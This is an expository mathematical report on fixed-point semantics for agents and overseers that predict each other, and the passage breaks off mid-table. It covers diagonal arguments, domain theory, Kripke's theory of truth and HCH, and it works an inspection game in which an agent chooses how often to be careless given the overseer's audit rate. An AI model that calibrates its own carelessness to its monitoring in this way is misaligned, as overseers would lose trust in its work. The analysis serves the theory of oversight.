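# Fixed-Point Semantics for Agents That Predict Their Overseers and Themselves

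## Agents and overseers that predict each other

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions according to what it expects them to bring about. The environment it predicts often includes someone who is predicting it. For example, a tax inspector tries to guess which firms cheat, while the firms try to guess which of them the inspector will visit. In this report, an overseer is any process that predicts or inspects an agent and acts on the result.

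When an agent and its overseer predict each other, the correct prediction depends on itself. A fixed point of a function f is a value x for which f(x) = x. Let f take a prediction about the agent and the overseer and return what they do in response to it. A fixed point of this f is a prediction that remains correct after both have reacted to it. A fixed-point semantics gives a circular definition meaning by assigning it a fixed point. Circular predictions, like functions in general, can have different numbers of fixed points. Among the ordinary numbers, x + 1 has none, x² has two (0 and 1), and a function that returns its input unchanged has one for every input.

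Most theories of rational choice avoid the problem by placing the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of what goes wrong without that assumption, illustrates the usual picture with Alexei, who plays a video game and never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. The mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which weighs all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it never occurs inside an environment it considers. The survey's other character, Emmy, lives in the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of the world and is smaller than it, and it may contain copies of her or accurate predictions of her. An agent in Emmy's position is called an embedded agent, and an agent whose overseer predicts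 it is a simple example.

### Why mutual simulation never finishes

Suppose an agent and its overseer each have the other's complete program and try to predict the other by running it. The agent simulates the overseer, but the simulated overseer must simulate the agent before it can decide anything. That simulated agent must then simulate another overseer, and so on. Each simulation needs the result of the next, and there is no last one, so the agent never gets a prediction, however fast its computer is.

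*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes this loop and gives an example with a further problem, the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails; the first wins a dollar if the choices match, the second if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each predicts the other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second foresees this and plays tails. But the first foresees that too, and plays tails instead. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction, so perfect prediction on both sides is impossible even for players with unlimited time. The paper quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who concluded that a universal computer can predict any opposing machine but cannot do so perfectly while taking part in the game itself. Giving the players a device that decides which ordinary programs halt would not help, because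 a player with such a device is no longer an ordinary program.

One way to stop the infinite recursion is to let it end by chance. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. They start from Oesterheld's earlier program for a two-player game in which each player cooperates or defects. The program cooperates with some small probability ε; otherwise it simulates its opponent once and copies the simulated opponent's move. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1 and contains 1/ε programs on average (20 for ε = 0.05). With three players, each program has two others to simulate and starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is more than one for any ε below 1/2, so the tree of simulations may grow forever. Cooper and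 colleagues make the programs halt by giving them all the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to determine how many levels of simulation remain.

The drawback of this repair is that the action at the bottom of the chain is a default, not based on any prediction, and every program above copies it. If the default is defection instead of cooperation, the same two programs always defect.

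Proofs can take the place of simulations. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes a program called FairBot that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they are allowed to search through long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on proving that the other cooperates. The argument uses a bounded form of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true". Cooper and colleagues object that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output.

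### How a program can contain its own code

All of this assumes that the agent can hold a program which in turn refers to the agent's own program. A program can refer to itself without containing a complete copy of itself, which would make it infinitely long. It stores a template, which is a piece of text with a gap in it, and an instruction to fill the gap with a quotation of that same text. Carrying out the instruction produces the whole program, including the template and the instruction.

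Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, generalizes this. Suppose every program has a number. Then for any computable function f from program numbers to program numbers, some program e behaves exactly like program f(e). *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) gives the proof. For each number x, let q(x) be a program that runs program x on the input x and, if a number v comes out, continues as program v. We can write q(x) without running any program. Let b be a program that computes f(q(x)) from x. Program q(b) runs b on b, obtains f(q(b)), and continues as that program. So e = q(b) behaves like f(e).

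To construct a program with access to its own code, we can define a function f that takes a number n and returns a decision routine with n written into it as data. The theorem then gives a program that behaves as if its own number were written into it. Fallenstein and colleagues use the same technique to give two players access to each other's source code.

The theorem guarantees only that programs e and f(e) behave the same; the numbers e and f(e) usually differ. For example, the rule f(n) = n + 1 changes every number, yet some program still behaves exactly like the next one on the list. Running forever also counts as behaviour, so a program written to return the opposite of its own output satisfies the theorem by never returning anything. An embedded agent can therefore obtain its own description without being given it, but having that description does not guarantee that it can work out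 its own output.

### The diagonal argument

The program that reverses itself is one instance of a pattern that F. William Lawvere identified in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, first published in 1969. The paper derives Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox, and Gödel's and Tarski's theorems on the limits of formal systems from a single fixed-point result. Lawvere stated this result in category theory, but sets and functions are enough to follow it.

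Let X be a collection of programs, each of which outputs a yes-or-no answer about every program in X, itself included. Let g(x, y) be x's answer about y, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A predicate p assigns a truth value p(y) to every y in X. Program x represents p if g(x, y) = p(y) for every y. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) states the lemma in this form: if every predicate on X has a program in X that represents it, then every operation α on truth values has a fixed point.

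The proof takes a given α and defines the predicate p(y) = α(g(y, y)). By assumption, some program x represents p, so g(x, y) = α(g(y, y)) for every y. Setting y = x gives g(x, x) = α(g(x, x)), so the truth value g(x, x) is a fixed point of α.

Negation swaps 0 and 1 and has no fixed point. So the assumption must fail, and the proof shows where. Take three programs P, Q and R with these answers:

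| | about P | about Q | about R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P answers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q answers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R answers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal, reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the predicate "this program answers no about itself". It differs from P's row in the first column, from Q's in the second and from R's in the third. A fourth program's row would not match it either, because the predicate would then have a fourth entry, the opposite of that program's answer about itself.

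Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, treats such results as limitations rather than paradoxes, because a contradiction appears only when someone assumes the limitation is absent. Higuchi shows that in plain sets every predicate has a representative only if there is just one truth value, in which case there is nothing to predict.

Adding truth values is not enough to guarantee a fixed point, as Yanofsky shows. With a third value, "meaningless", negation can have a fixed point by leaving that value unchanged, but the operation that sends "true" to "false" and both other values to "true" has none. Probabilities behave similarly. The map from p to 1 − p fixes 1/2, but the map that returns 1 for p up to 1/2 and 0 above it has no fixed point. A theory that adds values therefore also has to restrict the operations, or the predicates,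 that it admits.

The lemma concerns one population that describes itself. Abramsky and Zvesper also give a two-party version, which fits an agent and an overseer more closely. It builds on a paradox due to Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler. Each party has a set of possible states of mind, and in each state it regards certain states of the other party as possible. The party believes a predicate if all of those states satisfy it, and assumes the predicate if those states are exactly the ones that satisfy it.

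Now suppose the agent can form any belief of the kind "the overseer assumes p". That is, for every predicate p on the agent's states there is an agent state x that believes this and regards at least one overseer state as possible. Let q be the predicate that holds of an agent state if it regards as possible some overseer state that regards it as possible in return. Then p and q agree about x:

- If p holds of x, take any overseer state that x regards as possible. That state regards all states satisfying p as possible, x among them, so q holds of x.
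- If q holds of x, some overseer state that x regards as possible regards x as possible too. It regards only states satisfying p as possible, so p holds of x.

If p is the negation of q, the agreement becomes a contradiction. However much computing power an agent has, there is at least one belief about what its overseer assumes that the agent cannot hold.

### Three cases

The lemma rules out a method that covers everything, but particular circular predictions may still be harmless. The three cases below differ in how many consistent answers they have.

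In the grounded case, the overseer audits if and only if a log shows an error, and the agent double-checks its work if and only if it predicts an audit. The log is fixed before either of them decides. The agent's decision depends on its prediction of the overseer, but the overseer's decision depends only on the log, so the dependence is not circular. If both rules are applied repeatedly to any initial guess about the pair (audit, double-check), the audit entry matches the log after one round, the double-check entry matches it after two, and further rounds change nothing. There is therefore exactly one fixed point whatever the log contains, and plain simulation finds it.

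In the self-fulfilling case, the overseer approves if it puts the chance that the agent defers above 1/2, and the agent defers if it puts the chance of approval above 1/2. Simulation never ends, for the reason given earlier, but there are two consistent answers, approval with deference and no approval with no deference. Each comes true if both parties predict it, and the rules favour neither. If the rules let both parties randomise when the chance is exactly 1/2, there would be a third answer, in which each puts the other's chance at 1/2 and tosses a fair coin. Stopping the simulations at random would produce an answer, but which one would depend on the default action taken where the chain stops.

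The self-defeating case has costs. The agent is careful or careless, and the overseer audits or does not. Care costs the agent 1, and being caught careless costs it 4. An audit costs the overseer 1, and carelessness that goes unaudited costs it 2. With the agent's payoff first in each cell:

| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Careless | −4, −1 | 0, −2 |

No cell is stable, because any definite prediction of what the overseer and the agent will do gives one of them a reason to act differently. An overseer that predicts care skips the audit, because auditing would lower its payoff. An agent that predicts no audit is careless, since 0 is better than −1. An overseer that predicts carelessness audits, since −1 is better than −2. An agent that predicts an audit is careful, since −1 is better than −4, and the cycle starts again.

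Game theorists address this by allowing probabilities. A pure strategy is a definite action, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined it as a kind of fixed point. One list counters another if each strategy in it does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second list. Several lists may counter the same one, and an equilibrium is a fixed point in the sense that it belongs to the set of lists that counter it. Nash showed that the set of lists countering any given list is convex (any mixture of two members is also a member) and that the countering relation is preserved in limits. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees a fixed point in every game with finitely many players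 and actions.

In the self-defeating case, let a be the chance of an audit and c the chance of carelessness. The agent's payoff is −1 if it is careful and −4a on average if it is careless. If a is below 1/4, the agent is always careless, so the overseer always audits and a is 1, a contradiction. If a is above 1/4, the agent is always careful, so the overseer never audits and a is 0, again a contradiction. Therefore a = 1/4. An overseer that audits only some of the time must be indifferent between auditing, which has a payoff of −1, and not auditing, which has an average payoff of −2c, so c = 1/2. This equilibrium, a = 1/4 and c = 1/2, is the only consistent prediction.

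This is an instance of the inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the game as one in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has an incentive to violate the rules. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the general solution. The rate of violation is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch (here 1/2), and the rate of inspection is the gain from a violation divided by the penalty (here 1/4). Each party's probability depends only on the other party's payoffs, so raising the agent's penalty from 4 to 8 would make the overseer audit half as often and would not change how often the agent is careless.

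An equilibrium can be consistent without being stable. Ishikawa and Fontanari model populations of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle the equilibrium without settling. In finite populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the two behaviours in each group. Because the citizens imitate rather than predict, the result does not carry over directly to agents that reason about each other.

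Random stopping fails here in a different way. Each party simulates the other once, treats the simulated action as certain and responds to it, except that with a small chance ε it stops at a default action instead. As ε shrinks, c approaches 1 − a and a approaches c, so both approach 1/2. The programs halt, but the agent has reason to deviate from the predicted behavior, because at an audit chance of 1/2 it loses 2 on average by being careless and would do better to be careful every time.

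Nash's theorem guarantees a consistent mixture, but classical game theory lists the players separately from the world they act in. Fallenstein and colleagues consider this a weakness because real players are ordinary physical objects. Three approaches try to give circular predictions a meaning for agents that are part of their environment. Domain theory, a branch of mathematics devised for recursive programs, starts from a value that stands for "no information yet" and applies the rules repeatedly. Higuchi proves that, for suitable rules, this leads to the least fixed point. A reflective oracle, introduced by Fallenstein and colleagues, answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may consult the same oracle, and it may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold being asked about. Logical induction uses a computable process to assign probabilities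 to statements each day, so that no efficient trader betting at those probabilities can profit without limit while risking only a bounded amount.

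## The least fixed point as the meaning of a circular prediction

Yanofsky's example shows that a theory with an extra truth value also has to restrict the operations it allows. Domain theory bases its restriction on the idea that a computation may add to its output but never remove any. Dana Scott introduced domain theory around 1970 to give mathematical meanings to computer programs, which often define a function in terms of itself.

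*Domain Theory and Fixed-Point Semantics*, a textbook chapter, compares two such definitions on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on:

- f(n) is 1 if n = 0, and otherwise f(n − 1).
- g(n) is 1 if n = 0, and otherwise g(n + 1).

Read as an equation, the definition of f has one solution, the function that is always 1. The definition of g has many, because it requires only that g(0) is 1 and that g(1), g(2), g(3) and so on all agree. Those could all be 1, all be 7 or all be undefined. A computer running g returns 1 for the input 0 and never finishes for any other input, which matches the solution where only g(0) is defined. Domain theory always uses the solution with the least information, as this one has.

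### Ordering values by information

Domain theory adds a third value to "yes" and "no": ⊥ (pronounced "bottom"), which means "no information yet". A yes-or-no prediction has this value while someone is still working it out. ⊥ also stands for a computation that never finishes, since a person waiting for its output has no information either.

The information order puts x below y, written x ⊑ y, when y contains all the information in x and perhaps more. So ⊥ is below both "yes" and "no", but neither of those is below the other, because they conflict. Pairs of predictions are compared entry by entry, so (⊥, ⊥) ⊑ (yes, ⊥) ⊑ (yes, no). One partial function is below another if the second gives every answer the first gives and perhaps more. Abramsky (2016), in *Information, Processes and Games*, also orders estimates of an unknown number between 0 and 1. Each estimate is an interval that contains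 the number, and an interval is above any wider interval that includes it.

A domain is a set with an information order ⊑, a bottom element and a limit for every increasing sequence x₀ ⊑ x₁ ⊑ x₂ ⊑ ⋯. The limit is the sequence's least upper bound, so it contains all the information that appears at any stage and nothing else. Some definitions require limits for every directed set, which is a nonempty set that contains an upper bound for any two of its members. Increasing sequences are enough for everything that follows.

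Abramsky observes that people read the elements of a domain either as states of a computing system or as states of someone's knowledge about it, and that switching between the readings is harmless. For an agent and an overseer, an element can stand for what each has concluded about the other so far.

### Functions that never withdraw output

Imagine an overseer reading a log that arrives one line at a time and may never end. Three rules for judging whether the log contains an error, adapted from Abramsky's examples, show what domain theory allows:

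- Rule A answers "yes" as soon as an error appears and otherwise gives no answer.
- Rule B does the same, but also answers "no" for an infinite log without errors.
- Rule C answers "yes" if an error has appeared and "no" if none has.

A function f is monotone if x ⊑ y implies f(x) ⊑ f(y), so that more input never removes or changes output. Rule C is not monotone, because it answers "no" before the first line arrives and would have to withdraw that answer if an error turned up later. Rule B is monotone, but it can answer "no" only after reading infinitely many lines, which no computation can do. Domain theory excludes rule B by requiring functions to be continuous (or Scott-continuous), a condition that only rule A meets. A continuous function is monotone and preserves limits, which means that applying f to the limit of an increasing sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … gives the limit of f(x₀), f(x₁),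 f(x₂), and so on.

This requirement also excludes Yanofsky's operation without a fixed point. If ⊥ replaces "meaningless", the operation returns "true" for ⊥, but its output changes to "false" when the input grows from ⊥ to "true". Negation is continuous if it leaves ⊥ unchanged.

### Kleene's theorem and the Knaster–Tarski theorem

Kleene's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous function f from a domain to itself has a least fixed point, which is the limit of the sequence ⊥, f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), and so on. The theorem is distinct from Kleene's recursion theorem.

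1. The sequence increases. Since ⊥ is below everything, ⊥ ⊑ f(⊥). Applying f to both sides preserves the order, so f(⊥) ⊑ f(f(⊥)), and so on.
2. The limit is a fixed point. Call it m. By continuity, f(m) is the limit of f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), … This is the original sequence without its first term, and dropping the first term does not change the limit, so f(m) = m.
3. The limit is below every other fixed point. Suppose f(a) = a. Then ⊥ ⊑ a, so f(⊥) ⊑ f(a) = a, and repeating this puts every term of the sequence below a. Since m is the least upper bound of the sequence, m ⊑ a.

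The factorial function is a standard example. Its recursive definition sets n! to 1 if n = 0 and to n × (n − 1)! otherwise. Let F take a partial function and return the values that the definition lets us compute from it. If we start from the function that is undefined everywhere, the first application of F gives 0! = 1, the second adds 1! = 1, and the third adds 2! = 2. After n applications, the values for 0 to n − 1 are defined. Every finite stage covers only finitely many numbers, but the limit of the stages is the whole factorial function.

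Step 3 is the best argument for using least fixed points to interpret circular predictions. If the least fixed point contains a definite answer, every other fixed point contains the same answer, so an agent can rely on that answer without knowing which consistent prediction its overseer has in mind.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem also guarantees a least fixed point, but under different assumptions. Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved a version for sets in 1927, and Tarski's *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955) generalized it to complete lattices, which are ordered sets in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Every monotone function from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, even if the function is not continuous. The fixed points also form a complete lattice, so one of them is the least.

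The proof defines the fixed point directly as a greatest lower bound instead of building it in stages. Let m be the greatest lower bound of all x with f(x) ⊑ x. For any such x, m ⊑ x, so f(m) ⊑ f(x) ⊑ x. Thus f(m) is a lower bound of these x, and since m is the greatest one, f(m) ⊑ m. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(m)) ⊑ f(m), so f(m) is itself one of these x, and m ⊑ f(m). Hence f(m) = m.

Without continuity, the limit of Kleene's sequence may not be a fixed point. For example, suppose the numbers 0, 1, 2, … are in their usual order, with two elements above them all, A and then B. The function f sends each number to the next one, and sends both A and B to B. It is monotone and its only fixed point is B, but the sequence starting from 0 has the limit A. Cousot and Cousot (1979) show in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* that repeated application reaches a fixed point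 if it can continue after infinitely many steps, resuming from the limit each time.

Predictions do not form a complete lattice, because no value is above both "yes" and "no". Fitting (1986), in *Notes on the Mathematical Aspects of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, proves a version of the fixed-point theorem that does not require a complete lattice. The ordering must have a smallest element, an upper bound for every chain (a set in which any two members are comparable), and a least upper bound for every nonempty set that has an upper bound.

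### The three cases

In the grounded case, suppose the log shows an error. The pair (audit, double-check) starts at (⊥, ⊥). The first pass gives (yes, ⊥), since the overseer needs only the log. The second gives (yes, yes), and further passes don't change it. If there is no error, the passes give (no, ⊥) and then (no, no). The overseer may act on the absence of errors here only because the log is complete before anyone decides. If the log were still growing, the overseer would be following rule C.

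In the self-fulfilling case, each party copies the other's value if its prediction is definite. If the prediction is ⊥, monotonicity requires a result below both "yes" and "no", and only ⊥ is below both. Kleene's sequence therefore stays at (⊥, ⊥) and never reaches the function's two other fixed points, (yes, yes) and (no, no).

The self-defeating case also stays at (⊥, ⊥), but it has no other fixed point, because a definite value for either party would have to equal its own opposite. The least fixed point alone therefore does not show whether a circular prediction has more than one consistent answer or none.

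### Truth as a least fixed point

Philosophers know the same three cases from sentences about truth. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) imagines explaining the word "true" to someone who has never heard it. The learner may call a sentence true whenever they would assert it, and false whenever they would deny it. At first this helps only with sentences that do not mention truth, such as "snow is white". Once the learner calls "snow is white" true, and if a newspaper printed it, they can assert "some sentence in this newspaper is true" and then call that sentence true as well.

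Kripke turns this into a construction. The predicate "is true" starts out undefined for every sentence. At each stage, the current interpretation of the predicate gives truth values to some sentences, and those values determine the predicate's interpretation at the next stage. The rules for "or" and "not" come from Kleene's three-valued logic. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise undefined; "not A" is undefined if A is. Under these rules, a sentence keeps any truth value it gets, so the construction is monotone. It must eventually stop producing new values because the sentences form a set. The result is the least fixed point, a language that contains its own truth predicate. A sentence is grounded if it has a truth value at this fixed point.

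| Prediction | Sentence | Value in the least fixed point | Value in other fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded case | "'Snow is white' is true" | True | True in all of them |
| Self-fulfilling case | The truth-teller, "This sentence is true" | None | True in some, false in others |
| Self-defeating case | The liar, "This sentence is false" | None | None in any of them |

Kripke also shows that statements can refer to each other and still be grounded. Suppose John Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. If Dean has also said something true about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false, whether or not Dean's statement about Nixon has a truth value yet. If Nixon's other statements about Watergate are false too, Dean's statement is true. But if everything else both men have said about Watergate is false, each statement is true exactly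 when the other is false, so there are two consistent answers, as in the self-fulfilling case, and neither statement is grounded. The wording is the same in every case, so we can't tell from the two statements alone whether they are grounded.

An overseer's rule can depend on the facts in the same way. Suppose the overseer audits if the log shows an error or if it predicts that the agent will be careless, and the agent is careless if it predicts no audit. If the log shows an error, the overseer audits regardless of its prediction, and this determines the agent's response. An overseer that simulated the agent before reading the log would never finish. If the log shows no error, the overseer's decision depends only on its prediction of the agent, and the two predictions again depend on each other.

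Kripke's construction is not a direct application of Kleene's theorem, because some sentences get their values only after infinitely many stages. One example is a sentence stating that every member of the sequence "snow is white", "'snow is white' is true", and so on, is true, where each member adds one more "is true". When the base language is arithmetic, the construction ends at the first nonrecursive ordinal, the smallest ordinal whose ordering no program can compute. The existence of the least fixed point follows from the Knaster–Tarski line of argument, and Fitting derives it without using stages.

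In a University of Amsterdam thesis, Jiang (2025) calls the least fixed point one of the two dominant current approaches to the liar paradox, along with the revision theory of truth.

### An overseer who consults itself

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, defines an overseer recursively. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The arrangement is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offers it as the best way he knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment".

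In domain-theoretic terms, let M be a machine that answers some questions and never responds to others, and let F(M) be the machine that answers each question as Hugh would with access to M. Then HCH should be a fixed point of F. Applied to a machine that never responds, F gives a machine that answers whatever Hugh can answer alone. Applying F again adds the questions he can answer with that machine's help. F is continuous as long as Hugh asks the machine only finitely many questions before he answers. If he waits for each reply, HCH answers a question exactly when it leads to a finite tree of consultations.

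Whether the tree is finite depends on how Hugh uses the machine. In the discussion under Christiano's post, the commenter Vaniver notes that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree is infinite and no work gets done. If he splits a hard question into easier ones, the answers can come back up the tree. Hugh could also pass on the history of earlier questions, to detect a question that eventually leads back to itself. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, suggests allowing only questions that are smaller in some well-ordered sense, but objects that the machine would then only help Hugh get sooner what he could have worked out alone.

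But the work involved may be enormous. A third commenter, cousin_it, asks what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day to think and could ask ten questions, which comes to about 1.1 billion days of thought. Christiano guesses that the people in such a tree could start with no knowledge of calculus and get to general relativity, but notes that most people are less optimistic.

The same commenter worries that HCH has many fixed points, some of them strange. In one, which is possible if Hugh consults the machine about everything, the machine gives every question the same "universal answer", which brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. The least fixed point excludes a universal answer that exists only because a copy of Hugh has already read it, since such an answer never appears at any finite stage.

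Scott induction, a proof method, generalizes this. *Part 1: Domain Theory Basics* (2026), an online introduction, explains that the least fixed point of f has a given property if ⊥ has it, f preserves it, and limits of increasing sequences preserve it. One such property is that every answer the machine gives is honest. A machine that never responds has this property trivially, and limits preserve it because they contain only answers that appeared at some finite stage. If Hugh answers honestly whenever the replies he receives are honest, then f preserves it too, so HCH is honest wherever it answers. The universal-answer machine may be dishonest even when Hugh meets this condition, because Scott induction applies only to the least fixed point.

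The result covers the ideal arrangement and may not cover anything people could build. Christiano's practical variants replace the machine with, for instance, a prediction algorithm's guess at what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. Nothing guarantees that training such an algorithm imitates the climb from ⊥. Christiano agrees that HCH has a class of solutions if the chain of questions need not end. If one of them is bad, he thinks people need to work to rule it out and should not count on a method to find the right one.

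### Programs that toss coins

Randomness can resolve a circular prediction that no outside fact settles. For example, a program might return 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise run itself afresh and return the opposite of the result. Let P(1) and P(0) be lower bounds on its chances of returning 1 and 0. These may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the program has not finished. Such a pair is a semimeasure. One semimeasure is below another if neither of its entries is larger than the corresponding entry of the other, so the bottom element is (0, 0).

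The program turns a pair (P(1), P(0)) into (1/2 + P(0)/2, P(1)/2), since half the time it returns 1 directly and half the time it reverses a fresh run. Starting from (0, 0), repeated application gives:

| Pass | P(1) | P(0) | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 5/8 | 5/16 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 21/32 | 5/16 | 1/32 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

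Pass n gives the chances that the program finishes within n runs, counting the original one. The limit satisfies both equations, since 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and half of 2/3 is 1/3, and is their only solution. The program refers to itself and reverses its output, yet it finishes with probability 1 and has a definite distribution. The random-stopping programs of Cooper and colleagues get their answers in the same way.

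Without the initial coin toss, the program would always run a fresh copy of itself and return the opposite output, so (P(1), P(0)) would become (P(0), P(1)). A fair coin's probabilities, (1/2, 1/2), are a fixed point of this map, but the least fixed point is (0, 0), which is correct because the program runs forever. For programs with more than two outputs, domain theorists use a general construction called the probabilistic powerdomain.

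### Why threshold tests fail

Sampling, which means running a program once and using the result, is continuous. As the lower bounds for the sampled program rise, so do those for the program that uses the sample. In the self-fulfilling and self-defeating cases, each party instead compares the other's probability with a threshold and acts on the comparison.

A program can act on a "yes" to such a comparison. The lower bound for the coin-tossing program first exceeds 1/2 on the third pass, when it reaches 5/8, and no later pass can lower it. *Part 1: Domain Theory Basics* calls properties of this kind observable: a computation that has such a property never loses it, and a computation that has it in the limit already has it at some finite stage. The inequality must be strict. The coin-tossing program returns 1 with probability exactly 2/3, but no stage confirms that the probability is at least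 2/3, because every lower bound is less than 2/3. Escardó (2009) shows in *Semi-decidability of may, must and probabilistic testing in a higher-type setting* that probabilistic tests are semi-decidable for a fairly general class of programs, which means that a program can confirm a positive answer in finite time but may search forever if the answer is negative.

Kleene's theorem can fail to apply when a program acts on a "no" answer about its own output. Suppose a program returns 0 if its own chance of returning 1 is above 1/2, and otherwise returns 1. Start from (0, 0), where the pair gives the chances of returning 1 and 0. The chance of returning 1 is not above 1/2, so the next pass gives (1, 0). That chance is now above 1/2, so the following pass gives (0, 1), and the one after that returns to (1, 0). The sequence does not increase, so the theorem does not apply. The textbook chapter *Domain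 Theory and Fixed-Point Semantics* gives the extreme example of a function that returns 0 if another program never finishes and 1 if it does. This function would decide which programs halt, and it is not monotone because it uses the absence of output as information.

One repair is to make the program wait for positive evidence before acting on a "no". It could return 0 once its chance of returning 1 is provably above 1/2, return 1 once its chance of returning 0 is provably above 1/2, and do nothing until then. This rule is continuous, but if we start from (0, 0), neither condition ever holds, so the program never returns anything.

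The same repair makes the self-defeating case continuous. The agent is careful once the chance of an audit is provably above 1/4, and careless once the chance of no audit is provably above 3/4. The overseer audits once carelessness is provably more likely than not, and skips the audit once care is provably more likely than not. Under these rules, neither party ever acts. At the equilibrium, the chance of an audit is 1/4 and the chance of carelessness is 1/2. This is not a fixed point of the repaired rules, because each probability is exactly at the other party's threshold and meets neither of that party's conditions. Reflective oracles handle such ties by allowing random answers at the threshold.

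### When the method gives no answer

The main objection to least fixed points is that they give no answer when agents interact strategically. If each party's decision depends on the other's, the result is ⊥ unless an outside fact or a coin toss breaks the circle. But the overseer in the self-fulfilling case still either approves or doesn't, because waiting forever for a prediction amounts in practice to withholding approval.

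The parties also cannot infer from the absence of a prediction that there will be no approval. A rule that withholds approval whenever the prediction is ⊥ acts on missing information, so it is not monotone. Kripke ran into the same limit. The liar sentence is not true in the least fixed point, but the sentence "the liar is not true" has no truth value there, so saying that the liar is not true requires a richer language. Tarski had earlier dealt with the liar by giving each language a truth predicate only in the language above it, and Kripke concedes that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

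An overseer could instead stop after a fixed number of steps and use a default. A program can do this, but the decision then depends on how fast the agent's program runs as well as on what it returns. The overseer could therefore treat two programs differently even if they have the same meaning in domain theory.

Defenders of the method can reply that ⊥ is correct when nothing settles the answer. The rules of the self-fulfilling case do not favour approval over its absence, so any definite answer must come from something outside the rules, such as a convention or a default. Kripke makes a similar point about the truth-teller, whose truth value can only be arbitrary. He considers the least fixed point "probably the most natural model" of truth, though he does not firmly recommend it over the others. On the defenders' view, anyone who wants a different fixed point must give a reason for choosing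 it.

This reply works well for the self-fulfilling case but less well for the self-defeating one, where the costs determine a single equilibrium and it is hard to maintain that nothing settles the matter. That equilibrium depends on what the parties do at exact ties, where a continuous threshold test never gives an answer, so the least fixed point misses it.

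## Building spaces of agents and beliefs with domain theory

So far, the unknown in each circular definition has been a single prediction, such as "yes" or a pair of probabilities. Domain theory can also solve equations whose unknown is a whole space. These equations arise when an agent's policy (its complete rule for choosing an action) takes the overseer's policy as input and vice versa, as when two programs read each other's source code. A theory of such policies needs a space A of agent policies and a space B of overseer policies, where the members of A are functions on B and the members of B are functions on A.

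### Why ordinary sets are not enough

Suppose every function from B to {yes, no} is an agent policy, and every function from A to {yes, no} is an overseer policy. If the overseer had 3 policies, the agent would have 2³ = 8, but then the overseer would have 2⁸ = 256 policies, not 3. Infinite sets lead to a contradiction too. By Cantor's theorem, any set has more yes-or-no functions on it than members, so A and B would each have to be larger than the other.

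Domain theory avoids this by allowing only continuous functions. Let V be the domain with the values "yes", "no" and ⊥. There are 27 functions from V to itself, but only 11 are continuous. Nine of these return ⊥ for ⊥ and any value for "yes" and "no". The other two are constant, with one always returning "yes" and the other always returning "no". V has only 3 elements, so it still does not match its own function space.

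In infinite domains, allowing only continuous functions can close the gap. The domain of partial functions on 0, 1, 2, … has as many members as there are real numbers, and there are strictly more functions from it to itself. But a continuous function's values on the finite partial functions determine all its other values, and there are only countably many finite partial functions, so the domain has only as many continuous functions to itself as it has members. Abramsky adds that the continuous functions from one domain to another also form a domain, with f below g if f(x) ⊑ g(x) for every x.

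### Policies that take policies as input

Let [B → A] be the domain of continuous functions from B to A. Let ⊕ stand for placing two domains side by side and merging their bottom elements. We can then look for two domains that satisfy

A ≅ [B → A] ⊕ V and B ≅ [A → B] ⊕ V,

where ≅ means that the members of the two sides match one to one, in the same order. An agent policy is then "yes", "no", ⊥, or a rule that takes an overseer policy and returns another agent policy. Because a rule returns a policy, it can respond to the overseer's response as well as to a fixed action.

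The solution comes from a sequence of finite stages. Each stage applies the right-hand sides of the equations to the previous stage, and the overseer's stages are the same as the agent's.

| Stage | Agent policies | Number |
|---|---|---|
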